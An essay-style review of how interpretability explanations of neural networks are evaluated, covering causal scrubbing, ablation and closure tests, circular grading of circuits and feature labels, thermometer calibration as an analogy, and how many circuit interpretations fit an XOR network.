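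Suppose a small network takes three numbers, and the proposed explanation is that component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B does the same for the second, and D combines the two checks. If so, A's activation on (5, 6, 7) should work equally well when the network runs on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both. The third number should not matter, so the researcher can replace it with the third number from any other input. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as the explanation allows, all in the same run, and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

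Redwood Research applied this to induction heads in a two-layer model. If "A B" occurred earlier in the text and "A" appears again, induction heads make "B" more likely. On the simple account, a head in the first layer records which token came before each position, and the induction head attends to positions where that record matches the current token. This account recovered only 35% of the model's performance. The researchers then let the induction head compare three consecutive tokens, allowed more information from the first layer to reach it, and treated three heads that attend to repeated tokens as a special case. The revised account recovered 86%.

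A more specific explanation allows more swaps, so it has more ways to fail. Redwood Research also studied a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. One explanation named the three heads that mattered and described how two of them worked, and it recovered 88% of performance. Another described only how the third head worked and recovered 84%. An explanation combining the two recovered 72%. A higher score alone is therefore not a good reason to prefer a vaguer explanation.

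Buck Shlegeris, who helped obtain results like these, later wrote that they had led his team to abandon interpretability research within months, and that he thought nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model.

### Why failure counts for more than success

Many tests of faithfulness rely on an assumption, stated by Jacovi and Goldberg, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. If an explanation leads to different predictions from the model's, it must have the reasoning wrong, because the same reasoning leads to the same predictions. That half of the assumption is uncontroversial, and it is all we need to refute an explanation. Confirming one requires the other half, that the same predictions imply the same reasoning, which is false whenever a model that takes shortcuts gives the same answers as one that uses sound reasoning.

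Passing a test can still be good evidence for an explanation if false explanations rarely pass. Suppose true explanations pass 95% of the time and false ones 60%. A pass then multiplies the odds that an explanation is true by 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6, while a failure multiplies them by 0.05 / 0.40, or one eighth. If only 5% of false explanations passed, a pass would multiply the odds by 19.

Failure can also be weak evidence. If the test distorts the model so much that true explanations fail 30% of the time, and false ones fail 40% of the time, a failure multiplies the odds that an explanation is true by 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75, which is only a small change. Nobody knows these rates for most scores in use.

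Ablation can cause this kind of distortion, and so can similar experiments on brains. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a brain region that zebra finches use for song. Suddenly silencing the region disrupts singing, but birds with permanent damage there recover. The sudden silencing also disrupts circuits further along, so the immediate effect is larger than the region's own contribution.

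False explanations pass tests for several known reasons. If two properties always occur together in the test data, causal scrubbing cannot distinguish a component that detects one from a component that detects the other. An explanation may also omit components that counteract a rule of thumb, like the negative name movers in the IOI circuit. The rule then appears to contribute more than it does, which can compensate for other omissions. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* adds that some false hypotheses pass because their effects cancel out.

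Jacovi and Goldberg warn against making explanations too easy to refute. Every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will find inputs it gets wrong. They would rather researchers measure how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs. On that view, the 86% for induction heads is a useful partial result that applies to text where repeating an earlier sequence tends to help.

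### Do heads that are active together work together?

Xu used closure tests to check a low-compute method of finding circuits, which looks for attention heads that are active at the same time. For each of 2,000 prompts, Xu recorded the largest attention weight that each head gave to any position. A head counted as "on" if that weight was above the head's own median and "off" otherwise. Xu then fitted a statistical model that predicts each head's state from the states of all the others, and grouped heads with strong links.

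Heads can also be active together because they respond to the same earlier signal, or because they make similar contributions that later layers cancel. Xu therefore ran the closure test on each proposed group, with five random groups for comparison.

The tests covered two dense models, OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B, which use all their weights for every token, and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer of OLMoE, a router sends each token to a few of 64 feed-forward networks called experts. Some of the text was natural, and some was synthetic, with repeated sequences that induction heads could continue. In the table, damage means a positive z-score for loss and negative z-scores for accuracy and the correct token's logit.

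| Model and text | Heads removed | z, loss | z, accuracy | z, right token's logit | Xu's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, synthetic | 5 | +1.83 | −1.97 | −2.68 | Pass |
| Pythia, synthetic | 25 | +2.05 | −1.16 | −2.06 | Weak pass |
| OLMo, natural | 10 | +36.4 | −50.6 | −50.9 | Pass |
| Pythia, natural | 9 | +1.95 | −9.9 | −52.5 | Pass |
| OLMoE, natural (the 637 prompts that yielded the group) | 22 | −5.64 | −0.22 | −2.97 | Fail |

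OLMo's raw results are easier to interpret than its z-scores:

| OLMo 1B | Loss | Change in loss | Accuracy | Right token's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text, intact model | 9.47 | | 1.00% | 2.56 |
| Without the 5 proposed heads | 11.33 | +1.85 | 0.25% | 0.99 |
| Without all 16 heads in the same layer | 11.25 | +1.78 | 0.60% | 1.48 |
| Without 5 random heads from that layer (average) | 10.07 | +0.60 | – | – |
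| Natural text, intact model | 6.03 | | 27.8% | 11.44 |
| Without the 10 proposed heads | 7.47 | +1.44 | 10.4% | 6.56 |
| Without 10 random heads (average) | 5.91 | −0.12 | – | – |

On natural text, removing the proposed heads cut OLMo's accuracy by more than half, while every random removal slightly improved the loss. The increase in loss from removing the proposed heads was smaller than on synthetic text, but its z-score was much higher, at 36.4 compared with 1.83. Xu explains that this is because the five random groups had nearly identical effects on natural text, with a standard deviation of 0.043 compared with 0.69 on synthetic text.

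The synthetic result is much weaker evidence. The intact model got only 20 of the 2,000 prompts (1%) right, and removing the proposed heads reduced that to 5. A loss of 9.47 means that the right token typically got a probability of about 1 in 13,000. Xu infers that the five heads carry essentially all of their layer's contribution to the induction task, but the model could hardly do the task, so there was little behaviour to explain. Pythia's loss on synthetic text was even higher, at 9.92. Mueller and colleagues advise checking that a model can do a task before looking for its circuit, which would probably have ruled out both tests.

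### A large fall in the logit and a small rise in the loss

On natural text, removing nine heads from Pythia lowered the right token's logit by 3.00 but raised the loss by only 0.05. Xu infers that the heads are essential for predicting the right token, and that the loss rose so little because later layers partly compensate for their absence.

The definition of the loss suggests a simpler explanation:

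loss = log Σ exp(logit of each token) − logit of the right token.

The right token's logit fell by 3.00 and the loss rose by 0.05, so the sum's logarithm must have fallen by 2.95. The logits of the competing tokens therefore fell almost as far. When every logit falls by the same amount, no probability changes, so the z-score of −52.5 greatly overstates the damage to the model's predictions. Accuracy is a better guide because a shift common to all tokens cannot change which one has the highest logit. Accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1%, so the heads mattered on these prompts, but Xu's advice to treat the right token's logit as the main measure looks mistaken.

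Random removals lowered Pythia's loss by 0.24 on average, so its z-score of 1.95 for loss is due more to random removals improving the model than to the proposed removal damaging it.

### The group that failed

On natural text, OLMoE's co-activation groups at first matched the known types of heads little better than chance. Xu measured the match with the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. The index was 0.006 for OLMoE and 0.350 for Pythia. Xu suspected that heads might work together only when the router chose certain experts, and therefore sorted the prompts into four sets by their routing. The index rose to 0.191 in one of these sets, which had 637 prompts.

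To check that this wasn't an artefact of searching smaller samples, Xu also divided the prompts at random ten times. The best index in these random splits averaged 0.085, with a standard deviation of 0.035. The observed value was 3.05 standard deviations above that average, so the statistical signal looked real.

However, removing the 22 heads this method picked out improved the model's predictions. The loss fell by 0.65 on the 637 prompts and by 1.25 on the others, compared with average falls of 0.08 and 0.20 when random groups of heads were removed. Xu concludes that researchers can use co-activation to propose a circuit but not to confirm one.

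The failure is less clear-cut than Xu suggests. On the 637 prompts, the correct token's logit fell by 1.52. Xu describes this as the wrong direction, although a fall counts as damage under the study's own criteria. The fall's z-score of −2.97 was larger in magnitude than the −2.68 with which OLMo's synthetic group passed. The verdict therefore depends on the loss, which is reasonable because the loss reflects the probabilities and the logit alone does not. But a study that followed Xu's advice about the main measure could have read this result as damage. Xu concedes that a gentler ablation than zeroing might change the contrast between dense and mixture-of-experts models.

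### How much weight the passes can bear

Five random groups are too few for a precise comparison. A proposed group no different from the random ones would do more damage than any of the five about one time in six. A standard deviation estimated from five numbers is also rough. If the effects of random groups follow a normal distribution, another random group would reach a z-score of 1.83 or higher about one time in ten. The natural-text results, such as the drop in OLMo's accuracy, are much too large to be explained by chance in this way.

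They could have a different cause, though. All ten of OLMo's proposed heads on natural text are in the first two layers, while the study's general protocol draws random heads from the whole model. Removing any group of early heads may do more damage, because every later layer depends on their output. Random groups from the same two layers would have been a fairer comparison.

Xu also chose what to test using labels from an earlier study, which had classified heads by where they attend, for instance to the first token or to the previous one. Xu used these labels to choose the number of clusters and favoured clusters whose labelled heads were of the same type. The tests therefore do not show that co-activation alone can find important heads. A comparison with groups chosen from the labels alone would show how much the clustering added.

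### From association to mechanism

Co-activation is an association, whereas removing heads is an intervention. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims about models using Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", which runs from associational to interventional to counterfactual questions. Evidence for a claim at one level does not by itself support a claim at the next.

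They illustrate this with a model that refuses harmful requests. If a layer's activations predict whether the model will refuse, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may say that the intervention affects refusal under the conditions tested. This result does not show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism or that the intervention will work against new ways of tricking the model. A counterfactual claim is about a particular case, such as which change would have made the model refuse a harmful request that it obeyed.

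In one respect, counterfactual claims are easier to test in a network than in medicine. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, but nobody can observe how the same patient would have responded to a different treatment at the same moment. The result of the rerun still depends on what the researcher holds fixed, and it applies only to that prompt. It doesn't show that a component is necessary in general, or that no other component could do the same job.

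Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found a clear case of association without use. They studied Coconut, a method for training a model to reason through a series of internal vectors, or "latent thoughts", instead of written steps. Each thought feeds back into the model to produce the next. On a path-finding task on graphs, earlier researchers had seen signs that the thoughts explored several paths at once, as a search algorithm would. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in a control model that replaced the thoughts with fixed, learned tokens and did not feed them back.

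They then removed the thoughts altogether. Accuracy on the graph task barely changed, from 98.0% to 97.8%, so the search-like pattern could not explain the model's success. On arithmetic, the same method produced a model whose accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7% without its thoughts. Whether a model needed its thoughts therefore depended on the task, and looking at the patterns alone would not have shown this.

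Xu found that what a head attended to did not always match the effect of removing it. After about a billion tokens of training, Pythia had heads that attended strongly to the previous token, but removing them did no damage. In an early version of OLMo, heads that would later attend to the first token did not yet do so, but removing them already lowered accuracy by 6.1 standard deviations more than random removals did.

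Interventions can show that a component affects an answer without showing what the component does, a distinction Hu and colleagues describe as causal relevance versus causal role. Removing a head may ruin an answer because the head supplies the answer, or because it supplies something that another head needs. To decide between such accounts, researchers have to work out where the accounts make different predictions. They can then check which later signals change after an intervention and which stay the same.

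Hu and colleagues take an example from research on mice. While a mouse waits to make a movement, activity in both halves of its brain predicts which movement it will make. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, that side's activity recovered soon afterwards, but when they silenced both, activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Each side could therefore maintain the plan for the movement and restore it in the other. Silencing only one side would not have shown whether the recovery came from the other side or from the silenced region itself.

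By these standards, a high faithfulness score supports the claim that a circuit is enough to produce an average result on certain prompts under a certain ablation. A passed closure test supports the claim that removing certain heads does more damage than removing random ones. Neither result establishes that the heads are "the mechanism", partly because a different set of heads might pass the same test.

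### Do published claims go further than their evidence?

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. They graded each method by the strongest kind of claim it could support, and each claim by its wording. Of the 185 claims with valid grades, 53.5% were worded more strongly than the method supported. In a typical case, researchers patched activations, which is an intervention, and then wrote that a component "encodes" something or that they had found "the circuit". In the 16 papers on circuit discovery, an average of 64% of claims were worded too strongly, compared with 35% in seven papers on practical applications.

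These figures depend heavily on how one reads a few common words. "The circuit" may only mean the circuit a paper describes, and some researchers use "encodes" to mean that information is decodable. Joshi and colleagues also counted cautious phrases such as "may encode" the same as confident ones. When they stopped counting gaps that rested only on conventional wording, the overall figure fell to 47.0%. But they classed causal scrubbing as counterfactual evidence, which seems generous, since Redwood Research itself says a false hypothesis can pass.

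Language models did most of the grading. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the original grades, and seven models, including Opus 4.5, repeated the grading. Their agreement on the size of the gaps was 0.56, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Joshi and colleagues caution that models trained on similar text may share biases. They also say nobody should cite the gap rate as evidence that findings in the field are untrustworthy, because it measures how readers might take the wording, not whether the results are correct.

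Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined whether papers state the assumptions that connect a score to a causal claim. For activation patching, one such assumption is that the patch does not switch on a parallel route that is normally idle. Their two human coders found that none of 30 papers had a section on these assumptions. Between 19 and 26 of the papers, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements, offered a score such as faithfulness as causal support without stating the assumptions this requires.

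The coders read only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, so they would not have seen a section in the body of a paper. Their agreement was also modest. In a smaller audit, one coder searched the main text of ten papers and again found no such section, although six papers discussed some of their assumptions. Only two of the ten clearly separated the score from the causal claim, and both were written mainly to show how such scores can fail.

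## Where does circularity enter the evaluation?

Scoring an explanation of GPT-2 against GPT-2's behaviour is self-referential, but this is harmless because the model may not behave as the explanation predicts. Similarly, we check a weather forecast for Paris against the weather in Paris, and it may rain on a day when the forecast was for sun.

A test is circular when its reference or its score depends on the claim being tested, so that a false claim would pass too. True and false explanations then pass equally often, so passing doesn't change the odds described earlier. Comparing a local replacement model's output with the original model's is circular because the two match however bad the features are.

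Few evaluations are this extreme. More often, finding an explanation and grading it share something that makes false explanations more likely, but not certain, to pass.

### When one score both finds and grades a circuit

Finding and grading can share the score itself. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, used reinforcement learning to train an agent to find circuits in GPT-2 small, and rewarded it for their faithfulness. The agent starts from 3,000 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. Khadka picks these in advance with EAP-IG, a method that uses gradients to estimate how much each edge matters. At each step the agent deletes up to 30 edges, deletes every remaining edge out of one component, or stops. Khadka then runs the model with the missing edges set to their values from a corrupted prompt, and computes

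f = 1 − KL / KL_cut.

KL is the divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's, and KL_cut is the divergence when no edges remain. The reward for each step is the change in

Φ = w(1 − k/K) − λ · max(0, τ − f),

where k is the number of edges left, K is 3,000, and τ is a target for f. The first term favours small circuits. The second is a penalty that applies only when f is below the target, and Khadka makes λ large so that the agent has little to gain from missing it.

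Khadka trained the agent on four variants of each of three tasks, including IOI, then tested it on seven other tasks. After further training on each new task, its circuits had an f between 0.89 and 0.995. These figures show that the agent learned what Khadka rewarded, but they are weaker evidence that the circuits are right, because wrong circuits with the same f and size would have earned the same reward.

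A high f was also easy to reach. The edges that EAP-IG chose already gave an f of at least 0.85 on every task when kept together, and Khadka says that any sufficiently large subset of them meets the target. Agents trained from scratch on the new tasks also met it, so Khadka compared the agents by the size of their circuits. Khadka left out induction because a faithful circuit for it was possible only with about 16,000 candidate edges. That was a reasonable engineering decision, but it removed a task on which the agent would have failed. Measuring faithfulness can still reveal a failure. ACDC, an older automated method that deletes edges whose removal barely changes the output, never got f above 0.72 on naming capital cities.

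Khadka recognised that the agent might exploit its reward, and checked the circuits it had found before the extra training in three ways:

- **Necessity:** removing the circuit from the full model brought f down to between −0.05 and 0.04.
- **Specificity:** random circuits with the same number of edges had an f of 0.00 on every task.
- **Recovery of known components:** on the six tasks for which earlier researchers had named components, the circuits contained 42 of the 44.

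The necessity and specificity checks also use f. They rule out a circuit that is no better than chance, but not one that reaches a high f by a route the model doesn't use. Random edges rarely form a working path from the prompt to the answer, so almost any circuit selected for high f would beat them. The necessity check would have been more informative if Khadka had also removed random groups of edges, as Xu did with attention heads.

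The recovery check is better because its reference does not come from the reward, but it may be easy to pass. The circuits had between 480 and 1,175 edges, while the graph has 158 nodes. If 480 edges were spread evenly, each node would have about six, so a circuit could contain all the named components along with most of the others. To judge the result, we would need to know how many named components a random circuit of the same size contains.

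Selection can inflate a score even when nobody trains on it. Khadka ran the agent sixteen times per task and kept the most faithful circuit. Suppose sixteen circuits all have a true f of 0.85, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest of the sixteen measurements would average about 0.90. Asiaee warns that estimates from a fixed sample can mislead in this way when researchers scan many candidates and refine their hypotheses as they go.

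Evaluating on fresh prompts solves this part of the problem. Geng and colleagues, for example, kept their discovery and evaluation prompts separate. Fresh prompts also guard against the risk that a circuit fits only the examples used to find it. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that swapping in equivalent examples of the same concept can yield a substantially different circuit. But fresh prompts do not help if the ablation itself distorts the model, because it will also distort the model on the new prompts.

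### When earlier findings become the answer key

Researchers often grade an automated method by whether it finds circuits that people have already published. *EXP-CAM* (2025) credits ACDC with rediscovering known circuits through activation patching. According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), the people who first found such circuits typically used patching too, along with careful manual analysis of weights and activations. The earlier work and the new method can therefore miss the same things.

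Patching between prompts about France and Italy, for example, misses the components that make the model name a city. An automated method that later uses similar pairs of prompts will miss them too, and will score highly for agreeing with an incomplete circuit.

Scoring a method against a published circuit can also penalise it for being right. Suppose a model really uses 40 edges for a task, and the published circuit contains 30 of them. A method that finds all 40 appears to have made ten mistakes, while one that finds only the published 30 gets a perfect score. This could happen with IOI, since the published circuit leaves out heads that lead GPT-2 small to its wrong answers. The circuits for IOI and for the greater-than task, in which the model has to name a later year, also failed all three of the strict statistical tests introduced in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*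 (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024).

Published circuits are still useful references. The IOI researchers looked at what each head attends to and correctly predicted which extra sentences would confuse the model, so their account doesn't depend on patching alone. Agreement with it is good evidence that an automated method can replace weeks of manual work. Khadka goes further and calls the recovery of named components "ground-truth recovery". That would be accurate if someone had built the mechanism into the model, but for GPT-2 small it means recovering what earlier researchers believed.

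### When interpretability outputs become training labels

Researchers can also train a model on old explanations, rather than only comparing new ones with them. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B. The "explainer" receives a feature's direction as if it were a token and writes a description, such as "city names". The training labels came from Neuronpedia, a website that stores automatically generated descriptions of features.

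Li and colleagues graded the explainer on 1,550 features kept out of training. In one test, GPT-4.1-mini judged how similar each new description was to the one on Neuronpedia. The Neuronpedia descriptions would score 100% by definition, even if they were wrong, and an explainer that corrected a bad description would lose marks.

This problem occurred in practice. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that the judge scored as zero and blamed the explainer for only 27% of them. Most of the rest came from faulty Neuronpedia descriptions, inconsistent judging, or features that are rarely active.

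Their second test is less circular. Another language model, called a simulator, reads a description and predicts how strongly the feature responds to each token. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the feature's real activations, so a wrong description should do badly even if it matches Neuronpedia's. The explainer scored 45.1 out of 100, compared with 43.3 for the Neuronpedia descriptions and 33.7 for copying the description of the most similar feature in the training set. An explainer that only reproduced the errors in its labels would have been unlikely to score higher than the labels themselves. But the lead of 1.8 points is small, and Li and colleagues had also trained the simulator on Neuronpedia descriptions, so it may be better at using descriptions written in that style.

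The paper's main claim is that a model explains itself better than other models explain it. Noisy labels weaken this claim less, because every explainer learned from the same labels. Llama-3.1-8B scored 45.1 on its own features, compared with 40.6 for Qwen3-8B, a different model of the same size.

Li and colleagues also trained explainers to predict the results of activation patching. These labels record what the target model did after a patch, so they do not depend on anyone's interpretation. Qwen3-8B predicted its own results exactly in 64.0% of cases, while Llama-3.1-8B predicted Qwen's exactly in 54.1%.

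In a control experiment, the researchers withheld the patched activation from the explainer, and Qwen still predicted 59.9% of its own results. Most of its success therefore didn't require reading the activation, and it did better without the activation than Llama did with it. Qwen's advantage may come largely from its ability to predict how a model like itself would respond to the prompt. The test is a non-circular measure of how well the explainer predicts patching results, but it provides only modest evidence that the explainer reads the model's internal state.

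### When a scorer can succeed without the explanation

A grader may give a high score without using the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found this was possible with some of the data researchers use to score feature descriptions.

Fuzzing, a common test, gives a language model a description and a snippet of text with some tokens marked, and the model outputs whether the marked tokens fit the description. On Neuronpedia, the typical test for a GPT-2 small feature has twenty snippets in which the feature is active and five in which it is not. The active snippets are 17 tokens long, and 91.3% of them have the strongest activation on the ninth token, because the software cuts each snippet around its strongest activation. The ninth token is therefore almost always marked in active snippets and almost never in the others.

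Chen tested a rule that outputs "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. On 500 random features, its balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on active and inactive snippets, so guessing gives 0.5. A rule that only counts the marks reached 0.969, because inactive snippets averaged 3.6 marks and active ones 1.9.

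Neuronpedia does not store which tokens it marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's code and had to infer which version was used. If the marks in inactive snippets were at random positions, the ninth-token rule would score 0.880 and beat the language models on only 523 of 1,001 runs, which could easily be chance. The counting rule does not depend on those positions, so its result is more reliable.

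The language models may not have used the shortcut in the data. For each of the three models Chen checked, the ninth-token rule gave the wrong answer on 16 snippets. The models rejected all five inactive snippets with a marked ninth token, and accepted nine or ten of the eleven active snippets without one. These results show no sign that the models followed the position of the marks, but 16 snippets is a very small sample. It is still unclear whether they used the number of marks.

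Chen also trained a small scorer on the stored snippets to predict which tokens activate a feature, and then took away the explanations in several ways:

| Condition | Score on held-out features | Share of the full score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested with explanations | 0.526 | 100% |
| Same scorer, given blank explanations | about 0.06 | 12% |
| Same scorer, given another feature's explanation | about 0.16 | 31% |
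| New scorer, trained without explanations | 0.438 | 83% |

The blank-explanation result may overstate how much the scorer depends on the explanation. The scorer was never trained on blank explanations, so it may have performed poorly partly because the input was unfamiliar. Zero ablation has the same weakness. The scorer trained without explanations avoids this problem, and it scored 0.438 from the snippets alone.

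A score of 0.526 is weak evidence of an explanation's quality, because a scorer with no explanation achieves most of that score. The original scorer did use the explanation, since it did much worse with the wrong one, so the 83% figure is not how often it ignored the explanation.

Chen then tested whether the shortcut changes which features look well explained. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among predefined answers, scored 49 features on the stored snippets and on ordinary text cut at random positions. The average score fell from 0.478 on the snippets to 0.331 on the randomly cut text, but the two feature rankings had a correlation of 0.732. Under a rule Chen had set in advance, this result did not show harm to the ranking. However, in a test on artificial rankings, the rule detected harm only once the shortcut made up 60% of the mixture, so it could have missed a smaller effect.

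The ordinary text is a much better test. The best rule based on position alone scored 0.015 there, and Jev scored 0.013 when Chen shuffled the explanations among features, so most of Jev's 0.331 with the right explanations must come from reading them. Chen recommends that every score be reported with the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation.

### How could anyone check the first thermometers?

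Scientists faced a similar problem when they began to measure temperature, as the philosopher Hasok Chang describes in his book *Inventing Temperature*. NYU's course notes on the book reproduce a table of three thermometers that agree at the freezing and boiling points of water, but when the mercury thermometer reads 50 degrees, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26. The best thermometer is the one whose liquid expands evenly as the temperature rises, but identifying that liquid seems to require a thermometer that already works. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* points out that gas thermometers had the same problem, because checking that a gas behaves ideally also seems to require a reliable thermometer.

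In *Changing Order* (1985), the sociologist Harry Collins made the more general argument, known as the experimenter's regress, that scientists judge an instrument by whether it gives good results and judge the results by whether the instrument is good. One of his cases was the physicist Joseph Weber, who claimed to have detected gravitational waves when other groups could not. To know whether Weber's detector worked, scientists had to know whether there were waves of that strength to detect, and they needed a working detector to find out. Perovic explains in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (2017) that Collins thought scientists escape the circle through agreement that comes from outside the experiment.

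The philosopher Allan Franklin replied that calibration gives physicists a good reason to trust some instruments. They can feed a detector an artificial signal of known strength and see whether it responds. Collins did not think this was decisive, because someone has to accept that the artificial signal is a fair substitute for the real one. According to a Cardiff University page on Collins's work, Weber could have defended his case for longer by rejecting the calibration.

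Coherentists, by contrast, think that beliefs can support one another without any of them being certain, so on their view scientists don't need a perfect thermometer to start with. The HPS Podcast describes what Chang calls "epistemic iteration" as starting from an imperfect position and using the results to correct it. People's sense of hot and cold was good enough to show that liquids expand when heated. Thermometers that used this expansion then showed that the sense of hot and cold is unreliable, for instance when the same water feels warm to one hand and cool to the other.

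Thermometers could also fail a test before anyone knew the true temperature. In the 1840s, the physicist Victor Regnault required thermometers of the same type to agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers containing different amounts of air agreed closely. This was a good reason to prefer air thermometers, though it did not prove that they were correct.

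### Does mutual correction work for explanations of models?

In *Sensory Measurements*, Chang and Barwich (2015) argue that epistemic iteration applies to all measurements, including tests of smell. Interpretability shows signs of it too. Redwood Research's first account of induction heads scored poorly, which led the researchers to a more detailed account that scored much better. Li and colleagues trained an explainer on Neuronpedia's labels, and its apparent mistakes then exposed errors in those labels. Someone could correct the labels and train a better explainer.

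This works only if the methods make different mistakes. Mahmoud Jalloh, writing about calibration in high-pressure physics, raises the objection to coherentism that instruments can agree because they share a systemic error. Chang gives a similar warning about the case of Josiah Wedgwood, who measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. Wedgwood's critics preferred other standards that were no better established and whose "main strength was in their agreement with each other" (Chang, quoted in NYU's notes).

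Wedgwood's critics measured temperature using different physical effects, such as the time an object takes to cool and the expansion of air. Most scores for circuits, by contrast, depend on the same operation, which is to replace activations and look at the output. Even gradient methods like EAP-IG mainly estimate, with less compute, what such a replacement would do. If two of these methods agree, their agreement may only be about how the model behaves under replacement.

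The same concern arises when one AI system checks another's research. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems*, argue that agreement does not count as independent validation if the producer and the checker come from closely related training or selection. In 15 of the 21 automated research systems they examined, validation was only internal, through self-review, related models or benchmark feedback.

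*Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* observes that people can standardise the meaning of temperature but not of quality of life. Thermometers could converge because they measured the same quantity. Interpretability has no agreed definition of a feature, so its methods may disagree because they measure different things.

I therefore think the coherentist reply only partly succeeds. Mutual correction can improve explanations when one method uses evidence that another lacks, as when a feature's real activations show that its label is wrong, but it can't reveal an error that every method shares. To find shared errors, researchers need models with known mechanisms, which are similar to Franklin's artificial signals.

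### A test of independence

To judge whether an evaluation is circular, we can ask what finding the explanation and grading it had in common:

- **Data:** Did the researchers grade the explanation on the examples that produced it? In delphi, an open-source program for scoring features, Chen found that 10 of the 50 test examples for every feature had also gone to the model that wrote the explanation.
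- **Metric:** Did the search optimise the score that the researchers report?
- **Intervention:** Did both steps use the same kind of ablation or patching?
- **Labels:** Did the reference come from the same earlier explanations as the training data?
- **Judge:** Did the same model, or a close relative, write the explanation and grade it?

Testing a circuit on new prompts with the same metric used to find it is fine if the claim is only that the circuit reproduces an output under a certain ablation. Reusing the metric becomes a problem when researchers claim to have found the model's mechanism, because a wrong circuit could do equally well.

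The other half of the test is to ask what result would have counted against the claim, and how likely that result was if the claim was false.

| Evaluation | What finding and grading shared | Result that would have counted against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Khadka: faithfulness | Metric and intervention | An f below the target, which was unlikely because the candidate edges already had a high f |
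| Khadka: named components | Partly the intervention | Finding no more of the named components than random circuits of the same size |
| Li and colleagues: similarity to Neuronpedia | Labels | Descriptions that differ from Neuronpedia's, including those that correct it |
| Li and colleagues: simulator | Labels, through the simulator's training | Descriptions that predict real activations no better than copied ones |
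| Chen: Neuronpedia's fuzzing scores | Nothing necessarily, but the marks give away the answer | A rule that ignores the explanation scoring as high, which happened |
| Chen: Jev on ordinary text | None of the shortcuts based on position | Equally good scores with shuffled explanations |

Researchers can make this half of the test more convincing by writing down what would count as an unfavourable result before they run the experiment. Chen did this for the small scorer, which would count as relying on a shortcut only if it kept at least half its score with blank explanations and lost at least half on ordinary text. It lost 63% on ordinary text but kept only 12% with blank explanations, so Chen recorded the outcome as "not shown".

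## Can different explanations earn the same high score?

Two explanations can both predict everything the researchers measured, so even an evaluation with no circularity may fail to distinguish between them. Statisticians call a model's parameters identifiable if only one set of values fits the data, given the model's assumptions. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to interpretability, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed standard, such as perfect faithfulness.

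### Two ways to compute exclusive-or

Exclusive-or (XOR) takes two inputs, a and b, that are each 0 or 1, and its output is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The "not both" procedure checks that at least one input is 1 but not both: (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b). The "only one" procedure checks whether only a is 1 or only b is: (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a). Their intermediate values differ:

| a | b | a OR b | a AND b | a AND NOT b | b AND NOT a | Output of both procedures |
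|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The outputs match on all four possible inputs, so a researcher who only compares outputs cannot find out which procedure a network uses.

Changing an intermediate value can show which procedure a network uses. Suppose the network has two hidden neurons, and each holds one of the procedure's two intermediate values. The researcher runs the network on (0, 0) but replaces one neuron's activation with its value from a run on (1, 1). If the network uses the "not both" procedure, replacing the OR neuron's activation gives OR = 1 and AND = 0, so the output changes from 0 to 1. If it uses the "only one" procedure, both neurons hold 0 in both runs, so neither replacement has any effect. The normal output for both inputs is 0, so an output of 1 can't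 have been copied from the (1, 1) run.

We can also design a swap that affects only the "only one" procedure. With (0, 1) as the main input and (1, 0) as the donor, the OR and AND neurons hold the same values in both runs, so swapping them does nothing. But b AND NOT a is 1 in the main run and 0 in the donor run, so swapping it changes the output from 1 to 0.

These predictions are precise because we assumed we knew which neurons hold the values. In a trained network, the researcher has to find those neurons too. The more places there are to look, the more likely it is that a wrong procedure will fit one of them.

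### How many explanations fit a tiny network?

Méloux and colleagues trained a network on XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each, which is small enough to list every possible circuit. They ran each circuit on its own, with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that made no mistakes. They then looked for ways to interpret each of these circuits' neurons as logic gates, such that every gate's value followed correctly from the gates before it. They found 45,543 such interpretations, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

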